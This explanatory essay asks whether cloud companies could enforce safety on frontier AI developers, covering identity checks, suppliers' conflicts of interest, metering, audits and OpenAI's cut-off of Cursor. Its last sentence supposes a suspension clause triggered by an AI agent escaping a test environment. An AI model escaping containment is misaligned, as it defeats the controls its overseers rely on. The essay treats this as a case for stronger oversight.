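In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the rule would also have applied to foreign resellers of American cloud services and let the government restrict access for people involved in cyberattacks. It drew on two executive orders. The later one, issued by President Biden in 2023, also called for cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

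According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, another rule in January 2025 introduced a "Know Your Customer" form for companies that manufacture and package chips. The rule did not require cloud companies to check who later rented the chips.

Even if finalized, the 2024 proposal would have done little to enforce safety norms on American developers, because it covered only foreign customers. Identity checks would also reveal little about a developer like Anthropic, which Amazon already knows as a customer. The proposal could have exposed a foreign group secretly renting chips to train a dangerous model. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to American customers that use as much computing as a frontier developer.

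### Why a cloud company might not act

Cloud companies have strong reasons to keep frontier developers happy. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, while Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, so they gain from a developer's growth as well as from what it pays them for computing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

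Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year. At that maximum rate, a two-week suspension would cost the supplier nearly $580 million in rent. Suppose the developer's poor test security adds a 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost the supplier $2 billion. The expected cost is $20 million, so the supplier would rather not suspend the service. A supplier that owns shares in the developer has some reason to prevent an accident that would ruin the developer, but less reason to prevent one that mainly hurts other people.

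Suppliers also compete with the developers they serve. Google and xAI sell their own frontier models, so if either suspended Anthropic over a safety problem, Anthropic could accuse it of sabotaging a rival. Developers now compete with suppliers in the cloud market too. Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered the top ten cloud providers. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts their shares at 2 and 3 percent.

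Cloud companies have little influence over developers that have their own data centres. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal computing, so that Google couldn't avoid them by using its own chips. But Google would then be reporting on itself, and a government would need its own inspectors to check the reports.

### Meters, audits and shared standards

Cloud companies could automatically send metering data to a regulator whenever a customer's computing use passed a set level, so they wouldn't have to decide whether to report a valuable customer. Billing records are especially useful for this because they are hard for customers to falsify. However, they would show only how much computing a developer used, not how carefully the developer used it.

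Audit rights in the rental contract could fill part of that gap. An independent auditor could inspect a developer's test environments and tell the cloud company only whether they met the agreed standard, so the developer wouldn't have to let a rival's engineers study its unreleased models. Amazon already has a more limited right to ask some customers about their compliance. Heim and colleagues also hope that "confidential computing", which uses secure hardware to prove facts about a computing job without revealing its contents, could eventually replace some inspections.

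A common standard would make it harder for a developer to move to a more lenient supplier. Unless a government wrote the rule, competition law would probably require cloud companies that shared a standard to decide separately whom to refuse. Computing is in short supply, so OpenAI or Anthropic might have to accept an audit if two or three large suppliers insisted on it.

### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

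OpenAI's decision to stop supplying Cursor shows how a cut-off can work. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX bought its parent company for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of 12 November, and would not provide its future models in the meantime.

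OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that, under its contract, OpenAI had a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would obey its terms. It pointed out that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It also mentioned its responsibility to ensure that customers used its next model, Astra, properly.

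OpenAI also had a commercial motive, because it sells a competing coding tool, Codex. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) said the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". Outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive mattered, and the same would be true if a cloud company suspended a rival developer and cited safety as the reason.

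The threat was also fairly weak. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own accounts, or through Azure or Bedrock. Truell said he was talking to OpenAI to resolve the dispute, and it is unclear whether the shutoff went ahead.

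Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A cloud company that cut off a developer might hear the same complaint from other customers, who would worry about being cut off too. It could reassure them by stating in advance exactly what would trigger a suspension. OpenAI's contract with Cursor had such a trigger, a change of ownership. A cloud contract could instead use an agent's escape from a test environment, though it would need a much shorter notice period than the 76 days OpenAI gave Cursor.
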